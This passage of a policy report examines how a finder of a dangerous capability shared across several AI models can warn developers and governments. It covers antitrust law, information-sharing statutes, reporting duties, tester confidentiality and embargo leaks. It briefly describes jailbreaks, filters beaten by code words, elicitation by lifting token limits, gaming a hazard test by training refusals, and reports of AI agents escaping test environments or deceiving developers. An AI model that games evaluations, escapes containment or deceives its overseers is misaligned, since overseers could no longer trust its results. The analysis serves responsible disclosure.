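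No single government body could handle the whole finding. CAISI and the UK AISI are the best places to take it first, because both can test models and neither regulates companies. The UK AISI is a slightly better recipient for the full list, since Britain has less commercial interest than the United States in how the American and Chinese companies compare. CAISI is more likely to have access to versions of the American models without safeguards. A team that trusted both could ask them to check the result together.

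Mistral and Z.ai would still need separate routes. The EU AI Office has authority over Mistral, and the team could ask the office for a secure contact without describing the dangerous step. For Z.ai, the team could write to the company itself or ask CERT/CC to do so, as it did with DeepSeek. The US–China channel makes sense only if Z.ai does not answer and a release is close, because using it turns a technical warning into a matter between two governments.

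## What competing developers may lawfully share

Most developers that receive a notice about a shared capability compete with one another, so antitrust law limits what they may do together in response. They can usually warn each other about a hazard lawfully, but agreeing to delay products may be unlawful, and a court might suspect such an agreement even if the companies never made one.

### How a warning can lead to an antitrust claim

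Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a U.S. antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal "per se", so a court will not consider arguments about their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. Developers would have a much stronger defense if they invested in safety research together and each chose its own timetable.

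A good motive may not make an agreement between competitors lawful. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence because it amounted to an argument that competition itself was harmful. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to hold back their models on the ground that a race to release them was dangerous.

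A developer can notify competitors of a hazard without asking them to agree to anything. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares exchanges about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defensive techniques with the cybersecurity sharing that US agencies already accept. It treats discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment as a greater antitrust risk.

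Information about a dangerous capability belongs partly in both groups, because it describes a hazard and also shows how good a competitor's product is. If a finder told OpenAI that an unreleased Google model could attack a corporate network, OpenAI would learn something about Google's next product. The table applies the two law articles' distinctions to messages that a notice might prompt. The ratings are rough because the legality of any exchange depends on its facts.

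| What the developers exchange | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak, or a filter that blocks it | Low |
| A description of a hazardous task and a way to test for it | Low |
| Hazard test results for models already on sale | Fairly low, since a customer could run the same tests |
| Results for an unreleased model, or its launch date | High, because they reveal future plans |
| A promise that nobody will release a model until everyone has new safeguards | Highest, because it resembles a limit on output |

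Developers can also face antitrust claims over what they do after reading the notice. Suppose three companies receive it on Monday and all postpone their next models by Friday. Each may have decided alone, and under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, parallel behaviour by itself is not enough to bring a case. But if the companies spent that week on private calls, the postponements look more like an agreement. Each developer should therefore write down its own reasons before it hears what the others plan. The convener should not carry release plans between them, because doing so could make it part of the alleged conspiracy.

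An embargo on the finding restricts what companies publish about the hazard until an agreed date, but leaves them free to sell whatever they like. The legal risk rises if the embargo also requires them to hold back a model.

European competition law has a similar prohibition. According to the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company can break the law by accepting a rival's commercially sensitive information, even if it sends none back.

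### Amodei's waiver and OpenAI's reply

In September 2026, the heads of two leading developers disagreed in public about whether they needed the government's permission to cooperate on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In his view, officials would not have to attend the companies' talks but would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

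OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but did not want to wait for them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been talking for several weeks and needed no waiver. He cited airlines as an example of companies that help one another with safety.

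Amodei and Lehane were partly discussing different things. Amodei's plan included limits on development, which lawyers consider the riskiest kind of coordination. Holland & Knight give the example of capability checkpoints, where every company agrees that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass certain tests before further development. Lehane was defending conversations about safety. A notice about a dangerous capability is closer to those conversations, so OpenAI's position is stronger while developers are only sharing warnings. Amodei's worry becomes relevant if the recipients decide warnings aren't enough and want to restrict the capability together.

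US antitrust officials mostly shared OpenAI's view of the law. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who led the division in September, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that nobody had asked for one and that the administration was considering updating its guidance on cybersecurity sharing to cover AI.

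Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair who had warned of "moat digging", was more hostile. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion and objected most to companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Smaller competitors were also suspicious. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

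*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, going further than Amodei's narrow waiver.

The guidance that Woodward mentioned is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies told companies that properly designed sharing of technical threat information, such as attack signatures, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They did not extend that assurance to information about prices, output, customers or strategic plans. Developers could reasonably rely on the statement when sharing a jailbreak or an attack method, but less so when sharing a general finding about what their models can do.

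The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reported that they had issued no replacement after a public consultation that closed in May 2026. A convener that wants more certainty can describe its procedure to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. A letter takes time, so the convener should request it before there is a finding to share.

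Congress could settle part of the question. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. A finding about pathogens or network attacks that applies across a class of models would fit that list well. In September, a person familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill, but Bloomberg rated the chances of any AI proposal passing in 2026 as slim.

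### The lawsuit over a slowdown

A policy statement guides the agencies that wrote it but does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that the agreement made the subscriptions less valuable.

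The evidence in Huamani's account is public. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's essay of 12 September and the approving responses from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis that day. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Public agreement with an essay is not the same as a contract to delay a product, and the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies made one. In November, Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the case as new.

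The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows its own work for safety reasons. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. So even these plaintiffs allow a developer to restrict its own model after reading a notice. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had done something similar, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

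Cooperation on defence can also draw antitrust accusations. AI Central describes a ProMarket analysis arguing that Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Companies outside the programme could complain that they lacked a tool their competitors had. A convener can reduce that risk by choosing recipients based on whether their models have the capability, and by putting that criterion in writing.

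Even a weak lawsuit could expose a secret finding, because plaintiffs in US civil cases can demand relevant internal documents, which might include notices and the replies to them. A judge can limit who reads these documents, but lawyers may still see every message one day, so the finder should keep hazardous details out of routine correspondence.

### What the White House Accord adds

Eleven days after the lawsuit, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under another clause, summarised in Kumari's *US AI accord*, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices for making their systems safer. The Accord does not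 appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

The meetings give competitors a publicly acknowledged reason to discuss safety, and a finding about a shared hazard could reasonably come up there. But the clause is about standards and does not oblige a company to tell the others about a dangerous capability. Microsoft and Amazon, both FMF members, did not sign.

The president's signature does not protect the companies from antitrust claims. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that official approval gives no immunity unless Congress has provided for it. The companies should therefore keep minutes, have a lawyer present and leave release dates off the agenda, as they would at any meeting of competitors.

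### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has granted immunity in one relevant area. The 2015 Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the federal government for cybersecurity purposes. Companies that follow its rules, such as the requirement to remove irrelevant personal information, are protected from lawsuits over the sharing. CNA notes that the Act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws.

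The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 broadly exempts companies from antitrust law when they share threat information, but it does not allow them to divide up markets or exchange information about "future competitive planning". Federal and state governments also may not regulate a company's lawful activities using threat indicators that the company sent to the federal government.

An AI capability probably does not count as a cyber threat indicator under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as malicious reconnaissance, a security vulnerability or a way to defeat a security control. These all concern attacks on computer systems, so whether a notice about a capability qualifies depends on what the notice contains.

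- A flaw that a model discovered in an operating system is an indicator, and so is the pattern of network traffic that an attacking AI agent leaves behind.
- A jailbreak that makes a model write attack code is a harder case. It defeats a safeguard, but the Act's "security controls" protect a computer system and its data, while a refusal protects people outside the system.
- The statement that four companies' models can take over a simulated corporate network describes what a tool can do. It probably falls outside the definition unless the notice also explains the attack methods.
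- Help with growing a pathogen falls outside it altogether.

The finder of a cyber capability could therefore split the notice in two, putting the technical details of the attack in a document that the Act covers and the list of models in another, to which ordinary antitrust law applies. The Act would not cover any part of a notice about a biological capability.

The Act's protection may also end soon. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) gives the expiry date as 11 December 2026, which Congress set in a law approved on 2 September. Congress does not appear to have renewed the Act by early December. It let the Act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before reviving it. If the Act lapses again, earlier sharing stays protected, but new exchanges lose the statutory exemption. Companies would then depend on the 2014 statement, under which technical sharing carries little risk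 from the agencies but has no guaranteed protection from private lawsuits.

### Whether a notice triggers a duty to report

Under the three main laws, reading a notice about what a model can do will almost never oblige a developer to tell a regulator, because the reporting duties mostly apply only after an incident.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as injuries after a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
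| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | A similar list of incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |

If a tester tells a developer that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody has used the model that way, no incident has occurred under any of the three laws. That would change if the notice included evidence that someone had been harmed. California's rule on deception can apply without an injury, but only if the model deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A notice about that kind of behaviour in several models could start the 15-day reporting period for each developer.

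A notice can also affect duties unrelated to incidents. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. A company that had publicly claimed its model lacked the capability would have to stop repeating the claim once a notice with well-replicated findings showed otherwise.

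The European duties go further, requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks throughout a model's life. Those that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, have promised to update their risk reports to the AI Office if they have reason to think their safety case no longer holds. A credible notice of a dangerous capability could be such a reason. Meta refused to sign, so the AI Office would have to rely on the AI Act itself to get the same information.

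### Should sharing lead to reporting?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) opposes linking information sharing between developers with reports to authorities, because it expects that companies would then share less. It describes sharing as continuous, mutual and intended to prevent harm, while a report goes one way, to an authority, after a defined event. The FMF also argues that broad definitions of what must be reported would give regulators too many minor reports, and that voluntary channels suit near-misses and early warning signs better. It still sees a role for governments, and suggests that developers could voluntarily brief an agency about a new capability.

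This argument is plausible, but it leaves regulators dependent on the companies' goodwill. All six FMF members could learn that their models help with a pathogen, agree that the safeguards are adequate and never tell an official. Developers were slow to disclose their AI agents' breakouts in 2026, which is a reason for concern. Karpf (2026) argues more generally in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies racing for customers and investors should not be trusted to police themselves.

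Both sides could accept a rule that requires a developer to report any confirmed capability above a certain hazard threshold, whether it learned of the capability from its own tests, a competitor or an academic, and whether or not it had joined a sharing agreement. Testing would also have to be compulsory, because otherwise a company could escape the duty by not looking for such capabilities. With both requirements in place, companies would gain nothing by avoiding notices from others.

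Amodei now supports something close to this. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to him, his second essay, published on 30 November, calls for compulsory risk assessments before a company trains or internally uses a new frontier model. Companies would publicly disclose serious incidents and share sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it. This would let a regulator learn of a dangerous capability before anyone misused it. Hot Air objects that the evaluators would come from organisations with close ties to Anthropic, which is a reason to have a government agency choose them.

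### Testers' confidentiality contracts

A confidentiality agreement may prevent an outside tester who finds a dangerous capability from disclosing it. Testers who receive unreleased models, or versions without safeguards, usually sign one first. These agreements typically cover the model, its outputs and often the test results, and limit the tester to using them for the agreed evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

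These terms can block a class-wide notice at the start. A tester who discovers a dangerous capability in one developer's unreleased model may not be allowed to tell a second developer to look for it. If the tester works for both companies, it may know that both models have the capability and still be unable to tell either about the other. In April 2026, a tester with early access to both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could have been in that position regarding the simulated network attack.

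The tester can usually run its own standard test on the second developer's model, as long as it designed the test before it saw the first developer's model. If it wrote the test because of what the first model did, the first developer could argue that the test itself contains confidential information. An academic who finds the capability through an ordinary customer account has normally signed no confidentiality contract and has more freedom, though the service's terms of use still apply.

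Whistleblower laws offer limited help. SB 53 protects certain employees of developers who report catastrophic dangers, but not outside testers. Federal trade-secret law protects people who confidentially report suspected legal violations to officials, but having a dangerous capability is not a violation. A tester could ask the developer for permission to share a finding, but the developer has little reason to agree if the news might delay its launch.

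Testers should negotiate an exception to their confidentiality agreement before they receive the model. It could allow them to tell a named government institute, such as the UK AISI, that the model met a stated threshold on a stated test, without disclosing its scores, methods or release date. The institute could then ask other developers for access and run the test itself. This would protect the developer's trade secrets, and the tester would not need to ask for consent after finding the capability, when the developer is least willing to give it.

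Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access to a company, makes such clauses more urgent. Their duties include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents, but a dangerous capability that nobody has misused may not count as an incident. An organisation with evaluators in several companies will often be the first to notice that their models share a capability, and its contracts will determine whether it may tell anyone.

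## How a notice can help the least careful developer

A finder who is legally free to warn several developers still has to consider what the least careful of them might do with the warning. That developer is the most likely to leak the finding, ignore it or use it to advance its own models. It might do so without malice, for example because its security staff are overworked or a law requires it to pass the finding to its government.

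One careless developer can do more damage to an embargo than several careful ones. Suppose six developers each have a 2% chance of leaking the finding and a seventh has a 30% chance, all independently. The finding stays secret with probability 0.98^6 × 0.7, or about 62%. Without the seventh developer, that probability would be 89%. Adding six more careful developers instead would lower it only to 78%. These numbers are invented, but embargoes in software security carry a similar risk. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that the chance of an embargo failing "grows dramatically" as more parties join.

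### What each part of a notice is worth to a careless recipient

Suppose a tester tells seven developers that four companies' models, with their safeguards off, can guide a novice through a dangerous step in growing a pathogen. A complete notice would state that the capability exists, explain how the tester elicited it, include the test, describe a safeguard that blocks it, and name the four companies. Both honest and careless developers could use all of this.

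A notice reveals that the capability exists. An honest developer would respond by testing its own models, but a careless one might start training for the skill, or hint at the finding in public to look well informed. This is also the easiest part of the notice to pass to a government, because it fits in one sentence.

The testers may have elicited the capability only by giving the models a certain tool or many more tokens. A developer that doesn't know this may test its model badly and sincerely reply that it has no problem. But the same details also show a careless developer what to improve. A rival that knew only that GPT-5.5 did better once AISI lifted the cap on tokens would try giving its own model more tokens before paying for new training. If the details leaked, customers of the affected models could use them too.

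A developer could misuse a test included in the notice. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a grader accepts, and a test that a program can grade could supply those rewards. Engineers could also misuse the test less deliberately, for example by comparing several versions of a model and keeping the one that scored highest. Or the developer could train its model to refuse those particular questions and then report that the model had passed. In each case the finder could no longer trust the test on that developer's models.

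If a notice describes a working safeguard, such as a filter that looks for the names of certain organisms, anyone who learns this can use code words. The examples that engineers use to train the filter may be more dangerous than its description, since a collection of harmful questions with correct answers could also teach a model the subject. A careless developer could read about the safeguard, decline to adopt it, and gain the customers whose requests its rivals now refuse.

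If a notice names the affected companies, a competitor could give the names to journalists or regulators. A company that trains on other models' answers would learn whose answers to collect, and an intelligence service would learn which company's model to steal.

There is a realistic danger that a developer will advertise the capability described in a notice, because some dangerous capabilities are also selling points. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* reports a claim by Z.ai (also called Zhipu) that its model found 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 software projects. Z.ai published that figure to promote the model. A company in its position might take a confidential notice about network attacks as a sign that its next launch would attract attention.

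If a developer ignores the notice, it gains nothing, but the finder has risked a leak without making anyone safer. The developer may also feel justified in ignoring it, as DeepSeek apparently did when it told CERT/CC that a reported flaw was only a traditional jailbreak.

### OpenBSD and the KRACK weaknesses

Software vendors have faced a milder version of this problem for years. In 2017, the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef found serious weaknesses in WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. An attacker within range could trick a device into reusing an encryption key and then read some of its traffic. Vanhoef called the technique KRACK, for key reinstallation attacks. Because the fault was in the standard, even products that followed it correctly were vulnerable.

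Vanhoef began telling vendors in mid-July and wrote to OpenBSD, a free operating system, on 15 July with a suggested fix. Publication was planned for around the end of August. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, objected that holding back a finished fix for a month was "very discouraging" to volunteers. Vanhoef let the project install the fix early, as long as it did not explain what the change was for.

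By then Vanhoef had realised how many products the weaknesses affected and had asked CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC sent a broad notification on 28 August, and the embargo ran until 16 October. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August, 47 days before the public learned why. Anyone who compared the new code with the old could have worked out the weakness and attacked other vendors' products. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone did, but Vanhoef called the compromise a bad decision and said OpenBSD would in future be notified closer to the end of an embargo.

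OpenBSD's developers saw it differently. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling*, a critical review of the project's record, quotes one of them, Stefan Sperling, who said they had kept to the original date and that Vanhoef had given "an agreeing nod". Sperling argued that even six weeks left OpenBSD's users at risk from everyone who already knew, and that the project had no idea who those insiders were. So the least careful recipient in this case had a different view of whom it was supposed to protect, had told the finder so at the start, and had not broken a promise.

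CERT/CC describes three ways of handling a vendor that discloses faster than the rest. The coordinator can shorten the embargo for everybody, tell the fast vendor later, or not tell it until publication. CERT/CC considers the last option nearly always the worst. Vanhoef chose to tell OpenBSD later.

Leaving a vendor out may not keep it from learning of the flaw, either. In 2018, OpenBSD was outside the embargo on a processor flaw called Lazy FPU, but de Raadt discussed the flaw at a conference before the planned disclosure date. OpenBSD's developers said they had discovered it independently. Colin Percival, a former security officer of the rival FreeBSD project, believed that somebody had leaked it to de Raadt.

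People who intend to keep a secret can also persuade themselves that it has already leaked. Unangst, an OpenBSD developer who has written about embargoes, says it is a relief to speak freely once a secret seems to be out, and that this makes people see signs of a leak where none exist. An AI company's employees could easily mistake a vague rumour, or a line in a competitor's safety report, for evidence of a leak.

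AI developers could also reveal a finding as OpenBSD did, by acting on it early. Suppose a developer receives the pathogen notice and its model starts refusing a narrow set of laboratory questions that it answered a week earlier. Rivals and researchers who query the model regularly might notice and infer which step had worried the company. They could then put the same questions to models that had not changed. A developer could make the change harder to interpret by restricting more questions than necessary, though this would make the model less useful to legitimate biologists.

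### Microsoft's early-warning programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the public hears of them, so that the companies can update their protective tools. Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement, which one of them broke in March 2012.

Microsoft released a repair for a Windows flaw on a Tuesday, and by Thursday code exploiting the flaw was on the internet. Microsoft said the code appeared to match what it had sent to its partners (Wee, 2012, *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*). Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised his own work in the code. According to SecurityWeek, it also contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, which helped to show that the leak came from within Microsoft's partner programme. In May, Microsoft removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech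 Technologies, from the programme and tightened its controls (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*).

This leak did limited harm because the public code could crash a machine but not take it over, and customers who had installed the patch were already safe. If somebody leaked the method for eliciting a dangerous capability, the developers would have no equivalent patch to offer.

The evidence for a leak in 2025 is weaker. That May, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025) reports that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. By 7 July, attackers were exploiting SharePoint servers. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, and Beijing denied involvement.

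The timing is suspicious, but the attackers could have learned of the flaw in some other way, and Microsoft has not said publicly that it found a leak. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports only that the company acted after investigating a possible leak. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from FDD, a Washington policy institute with hawkish views on China, goes further than the evidence by treating Microsoft's decision as apparent confirmation that Beijing passes the warnings to its hackers. It also says that Microsoft reportedly suspected another Chinese participant over the 2021 attacks on its Exchange email software, which compromised tens of thousands of organisations.

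Microsoft no longer gives "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, to partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* (2025) reports that these partners get a more general written description instead, and only when the patch is released. The rule depends on a partner's legal obligations, so Microsoft does not have to prove that anyone leaked. It also treats honest Chinese security companies the same as dishonest ones, and their customers now get protection later.

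An AI finder could copy half of this arrangement by withholding the elicitation method and the test from some recipients. The other half depends on a repair that makes the general description harmless by the time it arrives. Without one, the finder would be sending a general description of a capability that still worked.

### China's 48-hour rule

Microsoft's distinction is based on Chinese regulations that took effect in September 2021. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies must report software vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before a repair exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that exploits it. The ministry must share the contents of its vulnerability database with China's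 national computer emergency team. In effect, the Chinese government learns about flaws before users can protect themselves.

The duty also covers flaws that a vendor learns about from others. A summary by the law firm Han Kun says that vendors must file a report within two days of "detection or becoming aware" of a vulnerability in their products. A Chinese vendor that receives a notice under embargo therefore cannot lawfully promise to keep it secret. In late 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used component that Alibaba did not make.

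The regulations concern "network product security vulnerabilities", and it is uncertain whether that term covers a working AI capability. A jailbreak probably fits it better. According to investor news on Webull, a Chinese state research academy launched a vulnerability library for AI products in December 2025 under the ministry's guidance, so officials evidently want reports about AI. A separate 2017 law, which FDD cites, obliges Chinese companies to support national intelligence work. An employee at DeepSeek or Z.ai who was unsure whether the regulations covered a notice would have good reason to file it anyway.

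CERT/CC told DeepSeek about the 2025 jailbreaks 50 days before publishing. If the rule applied to that report, Chinese officials could have had it for about 48 of those days. Early access to a jailbreak hardly matters, but a government that received the elicitation method for a cyber capability could try it on every model it had access to.

The same problem arises with American developers. They have no equivalent 48-hour duty, but Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview's offensive abilities with US officials, and the NSA once kept a Windows flaw for its own use. A Chinese finder might reasonably assume that a detailed notice to an American developer would reach the NSA.

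### Learning that a goal is reachable

In all the software cases, the danger was that a recipient would let the information reach an attacker. But an AI developer can benefit from a notice even if it keeps the notice secret, because the notice may show that a goal can be reached, and how.

Learning that rivals' models have a skill helps a developer most when it is a surprise. Suppose a developer is considering spending $20 million to train its models in a skill that would earn $100 million if the training worked. Its researchers put the chance of success at 10%, so the expected return is $10 million and the company drops the idea. Then it receives a notice that three rivals' models have the skill. The researchers raise their estimate to 60%, the expected return becomes $60 million, and the project goes ahead, although nobody has told them anything about the method. If they had already put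 the chance at 50%, the company would have gone ahead without the notice.

This kind of misuse is also hard to detect. Auriemma's code and Microsoft's markers helped to trace the 2012 leak, but a developer that trained towards a capability could attribute the improvement to ordinary progress. A finder could similarly mark the test by giving each recipient a slightly different version. If a model did much better on its own developer's version than on the others, the developer probably trained on it. This method would not detect a developer that decided to invest in the skill without training on the test questions.

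### How much the news alone speeds up imitation

No study appears to have measured how much sooner AI developers reach a capability when they know a rival has it. The available evidence consists of a few cases, each with complications.

In a software example from 2018, Percival heard de Raadt's talk about the Lazy FPU flaw and wrote a working exploit in a couple of hours. Percival was an expert, and he learned more from the talk than that a flaw existed, so this is closer to a test of how much a partial description of the method helps.

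In an older case from nuclear physics, Britain was holding ten German scientists in August 1945 at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first doubted that the weapon was nuclear, and his rough reasoning that night implied that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Eight days later, he showed his colleagues a calculation that gave a far smaller, roughly realistic figure, which he had not reached in years of work on nuclear fission. But news reports had given him some clues about the bomb besides the fact that it worked, and doing a calculation is much easier than building a weapon.

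A closer parallel is OpenAI's September 2024 preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users but said that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more time to think. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model about ten weeks later and released the finished model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's announcement which approach to pursue, but it had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics months before o1. OpenAI also said it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much time the announcement saved it.

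Results on the simulated network attack suggest the opposite. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, but outside testers already had GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced its model, so OpenAI cannot have been responding to the news. The two developers used similar methods and reached the same capability at about the same time.

These cases suggest that news of a success mostly helps people who are already close to succeeding themselves, such as Heisenberg, who could use it in a way that a chemistry student could not have. This is not very reassuring for a finder, because the developers on its list, who are affected or likely to be affected soon, are already close.

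### Whether a notice adds anything to what rivals know

A sceptic could accept all this and still reply that the capability is hardly secret. Leading developers publish capability results in system cards, and AISI publishes which models completed its network attack, how often, and with what token budget. A rival could learn from AISI's website whether the attack was possible. Chinese officials discuss the subject openly too. *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that an official of China's cyberspace regulator told a press conference that frontier models' ability to find vulnerabilities was among the main security risks. She also mentioned models that had escaped from their test environments.

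Rivals also find the same capabilities on their own. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and SC Media reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding real software flaws. The claims are Z.ai's own, and the model did less well on other security and coding tests. The claims still make it implausible that a private notice that models can find serious software flaws would have taught Z.ai anything that month.

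The sceptic is largely right about cyber capabilities in released American models, but the argument is weaker when a finding involves companies that publish less. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021 and found model-specific safety results for only 31. Nine of those results were available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The review included no comparable figure for American companies, and the Chinese companies may have run tests privately. A notice that included Chinese models could therefore give recipients information that no system card contains.

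System cards also come out at or after a model's launch, whereas a finder with early access could send a notice while the model was still secret. They rarely contain everything a rival would need to copy a result, such as the private test questions used to produce a score.

| Part of the notice | Is it usually public already? | What a careless developer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | Often, for released American models | A reason to invest, mainly if the result is a surprise |
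| How testers elicited it | In part, such as the budget and tools | Probably the largest saving of time |
| The test | Some tests are, but hazardous questions usually are not | A training target and a measure of progress |
| The safeguard that works | In outline | Little, unless it leaks to people who want to get past it |
| The affected companies | Rarely, for unreleased models or companies that publish little | Material for publicity, and a model to copy |

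A notice can be useful even when every fact in it is public, because a named person at the company has to read it and answer. The sceptic's argument implies otherwise, since a notice that told a careless developer nothing new would tell a careful one nothing new either, and there would be no reason to send it. A message that said only "AISI's published results suggest that your next model may be able to do this, so please test it before release" would give a careless developer almost nothing, but a careful one might delay a launch because of it.

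A surprising biological finding is the hardest case for the sceptic. If testers discovered that an unreleased model could do a step in pathogen work that specialists had thought out of reach, no system card would mention it and competitors might not be looking for it. A notice would then be most useful to developers who wanted to prevent harm, but the elicitation method in it would also be most useful to a developer that didn't.

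## Deciding whom to tell, what to tell them and in what order

A finder with a surprising biological result can vary how much it tells each developer and when. To do that well, it has to judge how careful each developer is and which parts of the finding would do the most harm if misused, then decide which parts each developer should get.

### Judging how careful each developer is

The finder should judge a company by signs that an outsider can check, because the finder's general impression of the company will mostly reflect whom it knows there.

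| Sign | What the finder can check | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Outside audits, past break-ins | Whether someone will steal or leak the notice |
| Safeguards | How the developer's released models handle other hazardous requests | Whether the developer will act |
| A staffed contact | Whether a named person answers a harmless first message, and how soon | Whether anyone will read the notice |
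| Past conduct | Kept or broken embargoes, changes after earlier reports | Whether the developer will leak, ignore or exploit the notice |

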